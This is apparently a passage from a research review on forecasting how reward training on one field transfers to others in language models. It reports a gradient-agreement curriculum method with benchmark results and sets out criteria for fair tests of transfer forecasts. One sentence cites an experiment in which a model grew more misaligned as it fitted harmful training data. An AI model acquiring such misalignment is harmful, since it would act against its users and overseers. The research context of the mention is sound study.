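Gradients computed during reward training avoid this problem because they come from the model's own scored answers. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these gradients to decide what a model should practise next. They had 1,000 problems in each of six fields: mathematics, programming, logic, science, tables and simulation (working out what a program does).

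Transfer between these fields was uneven. Training only on tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training only on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a training step on one field should help another if the two fields' gradients point in similar directions, which is the kernel argument applied to whole fields.

The method trains on one field at each step and keeps a running average of each field's gradient direction. Storing full gradients would take too much memory, so it compresses the gradients of the last four layers into 4,096 numbers. Every two steps, it calculates the cosine similarity between each field's average and those of the other fields, and fields with higher similarity become more likely to be selected. It also gives some weight to fields where the model both succeeds and fails, since the model can learn most from these.

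The table shows average accuracy in percent after three runs of each method, on 14 benchmarks grouped by field.

| Way of choosing the next field | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| At random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the others | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Most to learn from | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient agreement and most to learn from | 33.9 | 31.3 |

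The method beat the best baseline by 1.8 points on one model and 1.6 on the other. The baseline in the fourth row differs only in leaving out gradient agreement, so its lower scores show that the gradients contain useful information about transfer between fields. The gain is small compared with the 14 points that random selection added to the Qwen model.

The evidence gives less support to forecasts made before training. For roughly the first 50 steps, the agreement scores differed little between fields. Tables then scored highest, and mathematics and programming lowest. The early scores may have been too noisy to show a difference, or the relations between fields may have changed as the model learned. Yang and colleagues found that updating the selection too slowly hurt performance, which they attribute to how fast the gradients change during training.

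Gradient agreement also failed to predict some transfer. The method trained less on mathematics than random selection did, and mathematics gradients agreed poorly with those of other fields. Yet the Llama model scored 46.9% on a standard mathematics test, against 41.9% with random selection. Yang and colleagues suggest that practice in the other fields improved general problem-solving ability, which did not show in the gradients at any one step. They do not report how well the agreement scores correlate with measured transfer between pairs of fields, so the method's success is only indirect evidence that the scores predict transfer.

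### What a fair test would need

Researchers should record their predictions before training, and should also choose the measure, the layer and other settings on a separate group of tasks from those they predict. Liu and colleagues came close to this standard for the layer, which they chose by how well the vectors steered the model, not by how well they predicted transfer. But they compared five kinds of representation on the same tables, so the best one would need a further test on new values.

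The number of independent results can be much smaller than it seems. Each of Liu and colleagues' tables has 3,185 cells for pairs of different values, but only 49 trained models produced them. One unusually good training run would affect a whole row, so leaving out random cells would be too easy a test for any predictor fitted to the data. Researchers should instead leave out whole tasks, both as training tasks and as tests, so that the predictor has learned nothing about them.

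A good forecast should also beat simpler ones. Suppose reward training on any task raises a model's score on logic puzzles by 10 points, because the model learns to finish its answers, and leaves its score on trivia unchanged. A predictor that always predicts a large gain on logic puzzles and none on trivia will correlate highly with the results, even though it uses no information about which tasks are similar. Subtracting each test's average gain before calculating the correlation would remove this advantage.

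Other useful baselines are the amount of pretraining text on each subject, the model's starting accuracy, the similarity of the tasks' descriptions and, where one exists, a transfer table from an older model. How much the model learns in training also matters. In one of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, misalignment generally increased as the model fitted its harmful training data more closely, so a predictor might look good only because some training runs had gone further than others.

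Researchers could forecast transfer in reward training from the model's own answers, without changing any weights. They would sample several hundred answers to each task, score them, and calculate the average gradient that the rewards would produce. The inner product of two tasks' average gradients forecasts whether training on one will help or harm the other, and how large the effect will be at first. If every answer to a task failed, the task would give no gradient, and the researchers would have to report that no forecast is possible for it.

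They could then train a separate copy of the model on each task and repeat the gradient measurement at intervals. If the strong claim is right, the measurement taken before the first update should predict the final pattern of transfer nearly as well as later ones. If only later measurements predict it, similarity would still explain transfer, but architecture and pretraining would not have fixed it in advance.
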